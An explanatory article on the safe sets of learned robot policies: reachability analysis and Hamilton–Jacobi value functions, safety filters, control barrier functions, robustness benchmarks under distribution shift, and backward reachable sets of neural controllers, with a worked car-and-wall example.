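# Safe operating regions of learned robot policies and how they change under distribution shift

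## Safe regions, learned policies and distribution shift

A learned robot policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands and is trained on demonstrations or by trial and error. The same policy can operate safely from some starting situations and cause a collision from others. The boundary between safe and unsafe situations depends on the policy, the robot's speed, the limits of its motors and brakes, and its surroundings. Engineers compute this boundary with reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that works out which states a system can reach or cannot avoid reaching. When an exact answer takes too much computation, they train a second neural network to approximate it. Both methods depend on a model of the robot and its surroundings. The boundary can move under distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions used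 to train a policy or analyse its safety and the conditions in which the robot operates.

### States, policies and safe sets

The state x of a robot is the list of numbers that fixes its situation at one instant: position, heading, speed, joint angles. The control u is the command, for instance an acceleration, and it has to lie within the hardware's limits U. The disturbance d covers influences that the controller does not choose, such as wind or another driver, and the analysis assumes that it stays within a bounded set D. The dynamics f give the rate at which the state changes:

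ẋ = f(x, u, d), with u in U and d in D.

A policy π maps its input to a control u. In the simplest case the input is the state x, so u = π(x). If the policy works from camera images, the input is only an observation o of the state, so u = π(o).

The failure set F holds the states that the robot must never enter, such as collisions. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, describes it with a margin function c, typically the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required clearance:

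F = {x : c(x) < 0}.

Being outside F concerns the present instant only. A robot can be clear of every obstacle and already moving too fast to stay clear. The safe set therefore has to take in the future, and there are two versions of it:

- S_best, the safe set under best control, contains the states from which some admissible control can keep the robot out of F at all later times, against any disturbance in D. (Computing it exactly means solving a differential game between control and disturbance.)
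- S_π, the safe set under the policy, contains the states from which π itself keeps the robot out of F at all later times, against any disturbance in D.

S_π can never be larger than S_best, because π is one of the controls considered in defining S_best. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (2023) relies on the same fact when it uses the worst future violation under any policy as an upper bound on the worst violation under the optimal one. Improving the policy can close the gap between S_π and S_best. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) gives a procedure that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, so that the policy's safe set grows towards the largest possible one.

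A set S is control-invariant if, for every initial state x(0) in S, some control keeps x(t) in S for all t ≥ 0. If there are disturbances, this must hold against all of them. S_best is the largest control-invariant set that does not intersect F. Smaller control-invariant sets that avoid F are equally valid, but they can be too restrictive to be useful. For example, the states in which a car is parked form a control-invariant set, but the car cannot travel anywhere while staying in it.

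A safety value function measures how safe each state x is. V_π(x) is the smallest margin c along the whole future path from x under the policy π, in the worst case over disturbances. V_best(x) is the largest such minimum that any control can guarantee. A state is safe if its value is positive and unsafe if it is negative, and the boundary of the safe region is where the value is zero.

For a fixed policy without disturbances, simulating the policy forward from x and recording the smallest margin gives V_π(x) without optimisation. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (Vats, Xia and Figueroa, 2026) does this for motion policies learned from demonstrations. It proves that the states with V_π ≥ 0 form the largest collision-free set that the unmodified policy never leaves. The policy cannot leave this set because the remainder of a safe path is also safe.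 The set is the largest because any other collision-free set that the policy never leaves contains only states with safe paths, and so lies inside it. The simulation can stop after a finite time, provided that the policy provably settles near a target outside F. Without that condition, a path that has been safe so far may still fail later.

Much of the literature finds the boundary of the safe region by computing the unsafe states. The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which, under worst-case disturbance, even the best control cannot keep the system out of the failure set F over a given time horizon. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. The failure set contains every state in which they are closer than that, and the tube contains every state from which the second aircraft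 can bring them that close whatever the first does.

### A car and a wall

Take a car that approaches a wall at 20 m/s. Its state has two components, the distance p to the wall and the speed v towards it, and F is p < 0. Under constant braking a, the car stops after v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it needs v²/(2a) metres. On a dry road the tyres allow 8 m/s², which gives 25 m. For a car moving towards the wall, then, S_best is the region p ≥ v²/16. Derajić derives the same parabola for a general limit on acceleration, as does Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*

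The region is control-invariant because, under full braking, p and v²/16 both fall at the rate v, so their difference stays constant. The larger region p ≥ 0, which only excludes collisions, is not control-invariant, because a car that reaches the wall with any speed left immediately leaves the region.

Suppose a learned policy never brakes harder than 5 m/s². It then needs 40 m to stop, and S_π shrinks to p ≥ v²/10. At 30 m from the wall, V_best is 30 − 25 = +5 m, while V_π is 30 − 40 = −10 m. The policy will hit the wall at 10 m/s, although another controller could still stop in time if it took over at that instant. Safety filters are used because of such states. A safety filter lets the task policy act and overrides it when its action is unsafe according to the safety value function.

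Rain halves the maximum braking deceleration to 4 m/s², which doubles the shortest possible stopping distance to 50 m. The outcomes of the three cases, each starting from 45 m, are as follows.

| Road and controller | Braking | Distance needed from 20 m/s | Outcome from 45 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry, best control | 8 m/s² | 25 m | Stops 20 m short of the wall |
| Dry, learned policy | 5 m/s² | 40 m | Stops 5 m short of the wall |
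| Wet, best control | 4 m/s² | 50 m | Hits the wall at about 6 m/s |

On the dry road, the policy was comfortably safe at 45 m from the wall, but on the wet road no controller is safe at that distance. A filter that still used the dry-road boundary would make the collision worse, because it would not intervene until 25 m, and the car would then hit the wall at about 14 m/s.

A robot that is not colliding can still be unsafe, because its inertia and limited brakes may make a collision unavoidable. Kim points out that this problem disappears for a machine that can stop instantly, which is how engineers often model a robot arm that follows commanded joint speeds. Among fixed obstacles, every collision-free state of such a model is safe, so experiments on it provide little evidence about a method meant for cars or drones. If the obstacles move, stopping may not prevent a collision.

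### The cost of each error

An approximate boundary can be wrong in either direction. A false-safe state is an unsafe state that the approximate boundary labels safe. Suppose the dry-road boundary at 20 m/s is placed 22 m from the wall instead of 25 m. A filter that brakes at that boundary brakes 3 m too late, and the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s. If the boundary were placed at 35 m, the car would brake 10 m earlier than necessary. False-safe errors happen easily near the true boundary because, as Derajić notes, a small error in a learned value can flip its sign.

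Needless caution does less harm each time than labelling an unsafe state safe, but it recurs on every run. Kim describes filters tuned so conservatively that the robot will not move near obstacles even where it safely could. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some of the learning methods compared kept their costs low by staying in safe regions and never finishing the task. A boundary that labels every state unsafe has no false-safe states, so a low false-safe rate means little unless the rate of safe states labelled unsafe is reported with it.

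A safety margin can trade one error for the other. Treating a state as safe only if V(x) is at least 5 m, for example, removes every false-safe state whose value is wrong by less than 5 m, but adds 5 m of caution everywhere else. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, trained a network to err towards labelling states unsafe, with a safeguard against labelling everything unsafe. They report fewer false-safe states and fewer collisions than the methods they compared it with, and only a very small increase in how often the filter intervened.

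### Kinds of shift and the assumptions they break

A certificate is a proof or statistical bound on safety that holds only under stated assumptions. A long record of successful trials is weaker evidence of safety. As Kim puts it, a system with a million successes can still fail on the next run if nobody has proved that it stays in its safe set. But a proof covers only the system it describes, and each kind of shift makes a different part of that description inaccurate.

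| Shift | In the car example | Assumption it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting states | The car arrives at 30 m/s, where full braking takes 56 m, after an analysis of speeds up to 20 m/s | The robot starts within the range, or with the frequencies, that the analysis covered |
| Dynamics and disturbances | Rain halves the braking, or a tailwind exceeds the modelled gusts | f is correct and d stays within D |
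| Obstacles and other agents | The "wall" is a lorry reversing towards the car | F is known and moves only as modelled |
| Sensor input | The distance sensor reads 10% too far, so braking due at 40 m begins at 36 m | Observations relate to states as they did in training and calibration |
| The robot's body | The car tows a trailer | The limits U, the dynamics and the robot's outline belong to the robot in the analysis |
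| The policy's own actions | The policy brakes a little later than the driver it imitates, and gets close to the wall at speeds that no demonstration contains | The data cover the states that the policy itself visits |

These shifts affect the two safe sets differently. Changes in dynamics, obstacles or the robot's body can move the boundaries of both S_best and S_π. A faulty sensor does not change S_best, since the car could still stop if the brakes were applied in time, but it shrinks S_π and makes a filter look up the value of the wrong state. New starting states change neither set, but they change how often the robot begins outside S_π. This invalidates a bound on the average failure rate but not a proof that holds state by state.

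The last row differs from the others because nothing outside the robot has changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, exclude it from their definition of shift for that reason. They count a shift only when one of five mechanisms changes: initial states, observations, the policy's implementation, dynamics or reward. They treat unfamiliar states that a policy reaches through learning as a consequence, not a source. This distinction matters less for a safety certificate, because a boundary fitted to the demonstrator's states is unreliable in other states, whatever led the robot there. The effect can also be severe. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some smooth, stable control problems, simple imitating policies do exponentially worse in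 execution than on the expert's own states as the task gets longer.

A safety certificate depends on the policy's implementation, which is easy to forget. Compressing a network to run on cheaper hardware can change its actions, in which case the certificate no longer describes the policy on the robot.

A distribution shift may not show in the data. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time and has a camera that shows left and right correctly. Later, the agent starts on the left only 30% of the time, and the camera is mirrored. The images show "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so their frequencies don't reveal the shift until the agent moves.

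### How far success falls under perturbation

Vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions, are the best-measured case. Many score above 90% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered those tasks in seven controlled ways. The policy π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera's viewpoint changed and to 6.6% when the arm's starting pose changed, but it scored 79.6% under altered lighting. Newer models do better on this test. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model scoring 96.8% on the original tasks reaches 80.0% across all the LIBERO-Plus variants without extra training.

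The gap between normal and changed conditions reappears on a harder benchmark. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 policies, most of them VLAs, under 22 changes made before the task begins and 20 made during it. The policies' average success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5% under normal conditions, from 33.9% to 71.2% under the first group of changes, and from 35.3% to 81.8% under the second. The VLA policy MolmoAct2, which performed best under the first group, fell from 97.2% to 71.2%.

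These figures measure task success, not safety. An arm that stops short of a can and an arm that knocks over a glass both count as failures. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats robustness results as evidence about safety only when they bear on a specific hazard. The benchmark does not measure S_π, but it does show how much a policy's behaviour can change when its conditions change. A boundary computed from the old behaviour may then no longer be valid.

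The result closest to a safety question is that the five existing policies in that comparison all succeeded less than 20% of the time when an obstacle was in the arm's path. Additional training on ten demonstrations for each of eight other tasks raised the success rate of one of them, π0.5, from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% when the camera's calibration changed. A remedy for one kind of shift may therefore do little for another.

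Policies failed far more often under combined shifts than under single ones. π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time under one change, 92.5% under another, and 12.5% under both. If the two changes had caused failures independently, its success rate under both would have been about 65%. The other four policies in this test succeeded between 9% and 13% of the time under both changes. Because there were eight evaluation tasks, a policy that always solved one and never solved the other seven would also score 12.5%, so the drop may partly reflect how this pair of changes affects particular tasks.

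## Computing the exact boundary with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

For the car and the wall, a formula for the stopping distance gave the boundary of S_best, but most robots have no such formula. A drone near an obstacle can brake, climb or turn, and the best choice depends on its speed, its tilt and the wind. For such systems, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the safety value function V_best, written V from here on, at every state.

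### A game between control and disturbance

The method treats safety as a game between two players. A controller picks u to keep the robot as far from failure as possible, and an adversary picks d to bring it as close as possible. The adversary represents the worst gusts, friction and modelling errors that D allows.

Let h(x) be the safety margin at state x (the function c used earlier). The value over a horizon of T seconds is

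V(x, T) = min over δ, max over u, of the smallest h(x(t)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T,

where δ is the adversary's strategy, a rule that turns the controller's commands into disturbances. Under the standard rules, δ may use the controller's present and past commands but not its future ones. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, chose these rules because they favour the adversary slightly. A controller that reacts to the measured state does at least as well as the computed value, so the method does not underestimate the unsafe set. The price is some pessimism. If a robot carries an unknown but constant load, the analysis lets the weight jump from one instant to the next.

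An optimiser can maximise the smallest margin, and the sign of that margin shows whether the robot collides. A yes-or-no collision result would give the optimiser little guidance. The minimum must be taken over the whole horizon. If the analysis used only the final margin, it could label a starting state safe even though the robot drove into an obstacle and out of the other side before time ran out.

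### The recursion

The equation for V is easiest to derive in discrete time and without a disturbance. Let s be the state, a the action and f(s, a) the next state. V(s) is the largest value that any sequence of actions starting from s₀ = s can give to the minimum of h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), ….

The present margin h(s) is the same whatever the robot does next. After action a, the robot faces the same problem again from the state f(s, a), and the best it can achieve from there is V(f(s, a)). The smallest margin overall is the lesser of these two numbers, so

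V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}.

*CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for several robot bodies, states the recursion in this form. With a disturbance d, the inner term becomes the maximum over a of the minimum over d of V(f(s, a, d)). For a fixed policy, the action is π(s), so the maximum over a disappears and the solution is V_π.

Because V appears on both sides of the equation, the usual method is to start from V₀ = h and repeatedly substitute V_k into the right-hand side to get V_{k+1}. V_k is the value over a horizon of k steps. It never increases with k, because extending a path cannot raise the minimum along it. Once V_{k+1} = V_k everywhere, V_k is also the value over an infinite horizon.

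The starting point of the iteration matters because the equation has other solutions. If no margin is below −100, the constant V = −100 is also a solution, under which every state counts as unsafe. Iterating from h leads to the largest solution, which is the true value.

### A grid worked by hand

The car moves along a line of cells, where p is its distance to the wall in cells and v is its speed, from 0 to 4. In each step the controller changes v by at most 1, and the car then moves towards the wall by its new speed in cells. The car fails if p is 0 or less. With h = p, a state is safe if its value is positive and unsafe otherwise.

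Take a car at distance 6 and speed 4. Its best action is to brake, which reduces its speed to 3 and its distance to 3. Braking again gives speed 2 and distance 1, and braking a third time gives speed 1 and distance 0. The smallest margins over horizons of one, two and three steps are 3, 1 and 0, so the starting state counts as safe over one or two steps but unsafe over three.

Repeating this calculation for every state gives the table below. After each backward step, the unsafe set at each speed contains all distances smaller than the one listed.

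| Backward steps | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed 4 | States that become unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Distance 0 or less, at any speed |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Speed 2 at distance 1; speed 3 at 1 and 2; speed 4 at 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Speed 3 at distance 3; speed 4 at 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | Speed 4 at distance 6 |
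| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | None |

The fourth step changes nothing, so the minimum safe distances of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 7 hold for all time. They follow the formula 1 + v(v − 1)/2, a coarse version of the parabola in the continuous example. Stopping the computation after two steps would have wrongly labeled one state as safe, the one at distance 6 and speed 4.

A disturbance enlarges the unsafe set. Suppose a tailwind can push a moving car one extra cell in each step. A car braking from speed 4 may then cover 4, 3 and 2 cells instead of 3, 2 and 1. The minimum safe distances become 1, 1, 3, 6 and 10.

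### The continuous equation

For a robot that moves continuously, let each step last a short time Δ. The recursion becomes

V(x, T) ≈ min{h(x), max over u, min over d, of V(x + f(x, u, d)Δ, T − Δ)}.

To first order, the inner value is V(x, T) plus Δ times (∇V · f − ∂V/∂T). Subtracting V(x, T) from both sides, dividing the second term by Δ and letting Δ shrink to zero gives

min{h(x) − V(x, T), H(x, ∇V) − ∂V/∂T} = 0, with V(x, 0) = h(x).

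The equation is a variational inequality: neither term in the braces may be negative, and at each state at least one of them is zero. Its parts have these meanings:

- h(x) − V(x, T) compares the present margin with the smallest one on the path. It cannot be negative, because the present instant is part of the path.
- ∇V is the gradient of V with respect to the state, and points in the direction in which safety improves fastest. Its product with the velocity, ∇V · f, is the rate at which the value changes as the robot moves.
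- H(x, ∇V), the Hamiltonian, is the maximum over u of the minimum over d of ∇V · f. It is the best rate of change that the controller can guarantee.
- ∂V/∂T is the effect of a longer horizon, which is zero or negative.

If h = V, the robot is now at the most dangerous point of its path. Otherwise that point lies ahead, and the second term is zero. In many systems V stops changing once the horizon is long enough, so ∂V/∂T = 0, and H = 0 wherever the most dangerous point lies ahead. For example, the car that brakes at 8 m/s² has the value p − v²/16, which stays constant under full braking until the car stops.

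V often has kinks, where it has no gradient. For example, a robot heading straight for a pillar can pass it equally well on either side, and the best action switches from one side to the other at the centre line. Mathematicians therefore use a generalised solution called the viscosity solution, which is defined at a kink by testing the equation with smooth functions that touch V there. Mitchell and colleagues proved that this solution gives the backward reachable tube. A 2026 paper has since added a condition to their result.

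A computer stores V on a grid of states and estimates the gradient from differences between neighbouring points. In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) write the update as V ← min{h, V + ΔH}, which is the same recursion with a small time step.

### Air3D

The standard test problem is Air3D, in which two aircraft fly at the same constant speed v and can only steer. The evader is the controller and the pursuer is the adversary. They collide when they come within a distance R of each other.

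Two positions and two headings make six numbers, but only the pursuer's place relative to the evader matters. Let x₁ be the pursuer's distance ahead of the evader, x₂ its distance to the left and x₃ the difference in heading. If the turn rates are ω_e for the evader and ω_p for the pursuer, the equations of motion, as given in *NeHMO* (2025), are

ẋ₁ = −v + v cos x₃ + ω_e x₂
ẋ₂ = v sin x₃ − ω_e x₁
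ẋ₃ = ω_p − ω_e.

The −v term appears because the evader flies forward, and the cosine and sine terms come from the pursuer's motion. The ω_e x₂ and ω_e x₁ terms appear because the frame turns with the evader. The margin is h = √(x₁² + x₂²) − R.

Both turn rates enter these equations linearly, so each side does best by turning at the maximum rate ω̄, either left or right. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the components of ∇V, the evader contributes +ω̄|q₁x₂ − q₂x₁ − q₃| to the Hamiltonian and the pursuer contributes −ω̄|q₃|. A solver can evaluate these terms at each grid point without searching over turn rates.

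A common version uses a speed of 5 m/s, a maximum turn rate of 1 rad/s and a collision distance of 5 m. The unsafe set extends far ahead of the evader but barely behind it.

Air3D is a useful benchmark because game theory can be used to calculate points on its true boundary. Mitchell and colleagues compared their computed boundary with about 240,000 such points. The average error was less than 3% of a grid cell, and the largest was about one cell. They also applied the model to about 1,600 cases from the air traffic control centre at Oakland, California. It detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

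The numerical scheme is designed to be accurate rather than conservative, so these errors can have either sign, and some states just inside the unsafe set may be computed as safe. The result also depends on solver settings. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) computed an unsafe set for a four-dimensional pursuit game that was about 7% smaller than a standard solver's, mainly because the two programs extended V beyond the edge of the grid differently and smoothed the solution by different amounts. With both settings aligned, the sets agreed to within 0.6%. The computed boundary is exact only in the limit of a fine grid, so in practice it needs a margin of at least a cell or so.

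### The cost of dimension

For the reference solution of Air3D, Givens and colleagues used a three-dimensional grid with 81 points along each axis. It has 81³, or about 530,000, cells, and one copy of V fills about 2 megabytes. They also tested their network on Air6D, the same game with both aircraft described in absolute coordinates. At the same resolution, a grid for Air6D would need 81⁶, or about 280 billion, cells, and one copy of V would fill more than a terabyte. They avoided that computation by taking the reference values for Air6D from the three-dimensional solution.

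Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells. It also requires about twice as many time steps, because the steps must be shorter on a finer grid to keep the computation stable.

Faster hardware has shortened computation times but barely raised the number of dimensions that are feasible. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively in up to three dimensions and found four or five slow but feasible. Tonkens and colleagues still put the usual limit at fewer than six. On one workstation graphics processor, Weekly and Bayen solved Air3D with 51 points per axis in 9 milliseconds, fast enough to repeat the computation while a robot moves. A four-dimensional game with the same number of points per axis took 222 milliseconds. They note that, with their solver, computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

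Larger grids are possible if some axes are very coarse. *Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs* (2025) solved a six-dimensional game between an attacking and a defending drone in three hours, on a grid of about 820 million cells. The two velocity axes had only eight and seven points for a range of 12 m/s, so neighbouring points were almost 2 m/s apart. The grid must also be wide enough to contain the unsafe set. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) points out that this requires some knowledge of the set before computing it.

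A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. A grid with only ten points per axis would have 100 trillion cells. Some systems can be split into smaller parts that a solver handles separately, and Bansal and colleagues describe such decompositions for drone models with six and ten dimensions. The combined result is exact in some cases. In others, the method treats the link between the parts as a disturbance, which keeps the result safe but makes it more cautious. For robots that can't be split this way, the usual alternative is to train a neural network to approximate V.

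### From value function to safety filter

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter as three parts: a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback policy, and a rule for replacing one action with another. The sign of the value function V serves as the monitor, and the fallback policy takes the action that attains the maximum in the equation for V.

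In discrete time, the filter checks each action a that the task policy proposes. If V(f(s, a)) is positive, the robot carries out a. If not, it takes the action a* that maximizes the next value. With a disturbance, the filter uses the worst next value over all d in D.

This is enough to keep the robot safe. Suppose V(s) > 0. By the recursion, V(s) is at most the best next value, so V(f(s, a*)) ≥ V(s) > 0. The fallback therefore leads to another safe state, and the filter accepts a proposed action only if it does too. By induction, V stays positive at every step. Since h ≥ V, the margin h also stays positive, and the robot never enters the failure set.

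On the grid, a car at distance 11 and speed 4 may keep its speed, because it arrives at distance 7, the smallest safe distance for that speed. At distance 10 it would arrive at 6, so the filter brakes. The state at distance 10 and speed 4 is still safe, with a value of 4, but one more step at that speed makes a collision unavoidable, so the filter has to check the next state rather than the present one. A filter on a real robot has the same problem because the robot keeps moving between control cycles.

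The proof uses the model at every step. It requires that f predict the next state correctly, that d stay within D, that the robot know its own state, and that V be accurate. The robot must also start at a state with positive value. If rain halves the braking, the action a* no longer leads to the state the model predicts, and the induction fails at that step.

### Nagumo's condition and control barrier functions

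One can check that a set is control-invariant without following any path through it. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed in 1942 that only the boundary matters, and the version for systems with a control input is simple. A closed set is control-invariant if and only if, at every boundary point, some control gives a velocity that points into the set or along its edge. If the set consists of the states where a smooth function B is at least zero, and ∇B does not vanish on the boundary, the condition is

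max over u of ∇B · f(x, u) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

For the car, the set p ≥ 0 fails this test, but the set p ≥ v²/16 passes, with a value of exactly zero under full braking. Every converged V also passes wherever its gradient exists, because its equation requires H ≥ 0 at every state, not only on the boundary. Tonkens and colleagues note that this condition is stricter than safety requires and can slow the computation.

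Nagumo's condition allows a robot to rush at the boundary and turn away at the last instant. A control barrier function (CBF) also limits how fast the robot may approach. It is a smooth function B for which, at every state in the set, some control satisfies

∇B · f(x, u) ≥ −γB(x), with γ > 0.

(The general definition replaces γB with any increasing function of B that is zero when B is zero.) If the robot obeys the inequality, B(t) is at least B(0)e^(−γt), so it can shrink towards zero but never become negative. *Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert, 2025) treats this limit on how fast the robot can approach the boundary as the real advantage of CBFs, since Nagumo's theorem already covers invariance.

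A CBF filter picks the control closest to the proposed one that satisfies the inequality. For most robot models this is a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve more than 100 times a second. In the car example, let B = p − v²/16 and let b be the braking deceleration. Then B changes at the rate −v + vb/8, and the inequality becomes b ≥ 8(1 − γB/v). With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter requires no braking at 45 m from the wall, 4 m/s² at 35 m and the full 8 m/s² at 25 m. A filter that switches only at the boundary does nothing until 25 m and then brakes fully. It interferes less often, but Wang and colleagues observe that it can cause jerky motion when the task policy keeps pushing the robot back to the boundary.

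Finding a valid B is the difficult part. Engineers can sometimes derive one by hand, even for a system with many dimensions, but limits on the controls make this hard. On the wet road, the function p − v²/16 can require braking at 8 m/s² when the brakes deliver only 4, and the quadratic program then has no solution. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) builds on work that avoids this difficulty by using a reachability value function as the CBF. Tonkens and colleagues prove that, except at its kinks, a converged V is a valid CBF for any γ, because its best guaranteed rate of change is at least zero and −γV is at most zero in the safe set. Other CBFs can be just as valid, but Derajić notes that they can certify at most the maximal safe set, which V recovers in full.

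Another option is to build the permitted rate of approach into the value itself. A control barrier value function multiplies the margin at time t by e^(γt) before taking the minimum, so a margin that shrinks no faster than e^(−γt) does not lower the value. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) presents this as a remedy for the caution of pure reachability controllers, which never let the value fall, even far from danger. *Viscosity CBFs* shows that if the CBF inequality is read in the viscosity sense, which does not require smoothness, the functions that satisfy it are exactly the time-invariant control barrier value functions.

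### A correction to the level set theorems

Level set theorems justify using the sign of V to determine whether a state is safe. In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found that Mitchell and colleagues' standard theorem for avoiding obstacles lacks a condition. For each state and control, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, meaning that any velocity on the line segment between two possible ones is also possible.

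In the counterexample, a point moves forward at constant speed towards a tiny obstacle straight ahead. Its sideways velocity is u + d, where the controller chooses any u from −1 to 1 and the adversary chooses d as either −1 or +1. By switching d back and forth very fast, the adversary can keep the point as close to the centre line as it likes, so the value at the start is zero and that state is unsafe under the old theorem. But if the controller sets u = 0, the point must drift sideways, because d is never zero. Once the point has drifted slightly to one side, the controller can steer fully to that side, and the point misses the obstacle. If d could take every value between −1 and 1, the adversary would set d = −u and cause the collision.

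Some theorems about reaching a target contain a separate error. They include the target's edge in the target and count a value of zero as success. In the second counterexample, the controller can bring the point arbitrarily close to the target, but the adversary can stop it from ever arriving. The corrected theorem requires targets to be open sets, which exclude their edges, and obstacles to be closed sets, which include them. For collision avoidance, a margin of exactly zero must therefore count as a failure, as in the grid example, and a value of zero as unsafe.

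The correction applies only to states where V is exactly zero. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) shows that a strictly positive or negative value determines the outcome even when neither condition holds. The correction therefore doesn't affect a filter that keeps V above a small positive threshold. Air3D meets the convexity condition anyway, because the pursuer's turn rate enters the equations linearly and can take any value between its limits. When the boundary is computed on a grid, numerical errors of up to a cell matter far more than this correction.

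## Backward reachable sets of a fixed neural controller

V_best describes what the best possible controller could do, but the robot runs a trained network. A proof about this policy therefore requires the states from which the policy itself fails. Simulation finds them one starting state at a time, and computing V_π on a grid introduces numerical errors of either sign. The methods below handle whole regions of states at once and err in only one direction.

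### Backprojection sets

For discrete-time systems, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) defines the backprojection set as the states from which the trained controller brings the system into a given target set in exactly t steps. The states from which some allowed control would do so form a larger set, and papers use the name "backward reachable set" for either. If the target is the failure set F, the backprojection sets for 0 to N steps together contain every state from which π fails within N steps. All other states belong to S_π for that horizon.

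The backward reachable tube, by contrast, contains the states from which every control fails. For the car at 20 m/s on the dry road, every control fails within 25 m of the wall, and the learned policy fails within 40 m. Without braking, the car also collides from farther away.

Computing a backprojection set exactly is intractable for most networks, and one cannot simply run the network backwards. A ReLU neuron, the most common kind, outputs max(0, z), so an output of zero could have come from any z ≤ 0. The weight matrices may also have no inverse.

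### The one-step method

Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, get around this with tools that only run forwards. They assume known linear dynamics, x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + c, and compute a set that is guaranteed to contain the one-step backprojection set of F:

1. Ignore the network. Find the box R that contains every state from which some control in U leads into F.
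2. Bound the network's output over R by two linear functions, so that π_L(x) ≤ π(x) ≤ π_U(x) for every x in R. An existing tool, CROWN, does this by replacing each neuron's curve with a straight line above it and another below it, then combining the lines layer by layer.
3. Find the box that contains every state x in R from which some control between π_L(x) and π_U(x) leads into F.

Steps 1 and 3 are linear programs, which optimise a linear quantity under linear constraints. Two programs per state variable find its smallest and largest values, which define the box. The resulting box contains every state from which the network leads into F, because π(x) is one of the controls that step 3 allows.

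In a small example, a robot stands on a 4 m track that ends at a wall, and p is its distance to the wall. It can move up to 2 m either way in each step, and it fails if p ≤ 1. Its controller is a network with one neuron, π(p) = −max(0, p − 2), which moves the robot to p = 2 in one step if p > 2 and otherwise leaves it in place. The robot never enters the failure set F from outside, so the true backprojection set is F itself.

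A 2 m move towards the wall can reach F from any p ≤ 3, so R runs from 0 to 3 m. On R, the network's output is 0 up to p = 2 and then falls to −1 at p = 3. It never exceeds 0 or drops below the line −p/3, so −p/3 ≤ π(p) ≤ 0. In step 3, the condition p − p/3 ≤ 1 gives p ≤ 1.5. The computed set is half a metre too large, so a robot at 1.2 m counts as possibly failing although it would stand still.

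### How the error accumulates

To go further back in time, the method uses the set it just computed, including any errors, as the new target. In the example, the second step takes p ≤ 1.5 as its target and returns p ≤ 2.6, and the third step returns the entire track. The true set is still p ≤ 1. The computed set is sound, meaning it misses no failing state, but it is too large to be useful.

Boxes make this worse because they fit slanted or curved sets badly. On the dry road, the car hits the wall under any control from states with p < v²/16. For speeds up to 20 m/s, the smallest box around these states extends to p = 25 m at every speed, so it includes a car parked 20 m from the wall.

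Rober and colleagues reduced the accumulated error by tracing each path to the original target. A state stays in the set only if its path can pass through every later set while obeying the network's bounds at each step. They tested this on a system with two state variables and a network with two layers of five neurons. The extra constraints reduced the excess area at the last step from 22 to 2.7 times the area of the true set's bounding box, and increased the computation time from 1.3 to 3.4 seconds.

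### Splitting and refinement

A curve is closer to a straight line over a short interval, so splitting R into pieces tightens the bounds. In the track example, splitting R into two halves gives the exact answer, p ≤ 1, because the network's output is exactly 0 on the near half and the bounds rule out reaching F from any state in the far half.

This method can require many pieces. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) needed at least five pieces per axis, or 15,625 in all, to prove that a linear drone model with six state variables avoids an obstacle. They then used random simulations to guide the splitting. Sampled states that the controller sends into the target give a rough outline of the true set, and the algorithm splits the piece farthest from that outline. A budget of 750 pieces was then enough, and the time fell from 1,365 seconds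 to 28. The result is still a proof because the samples only determine where to split.

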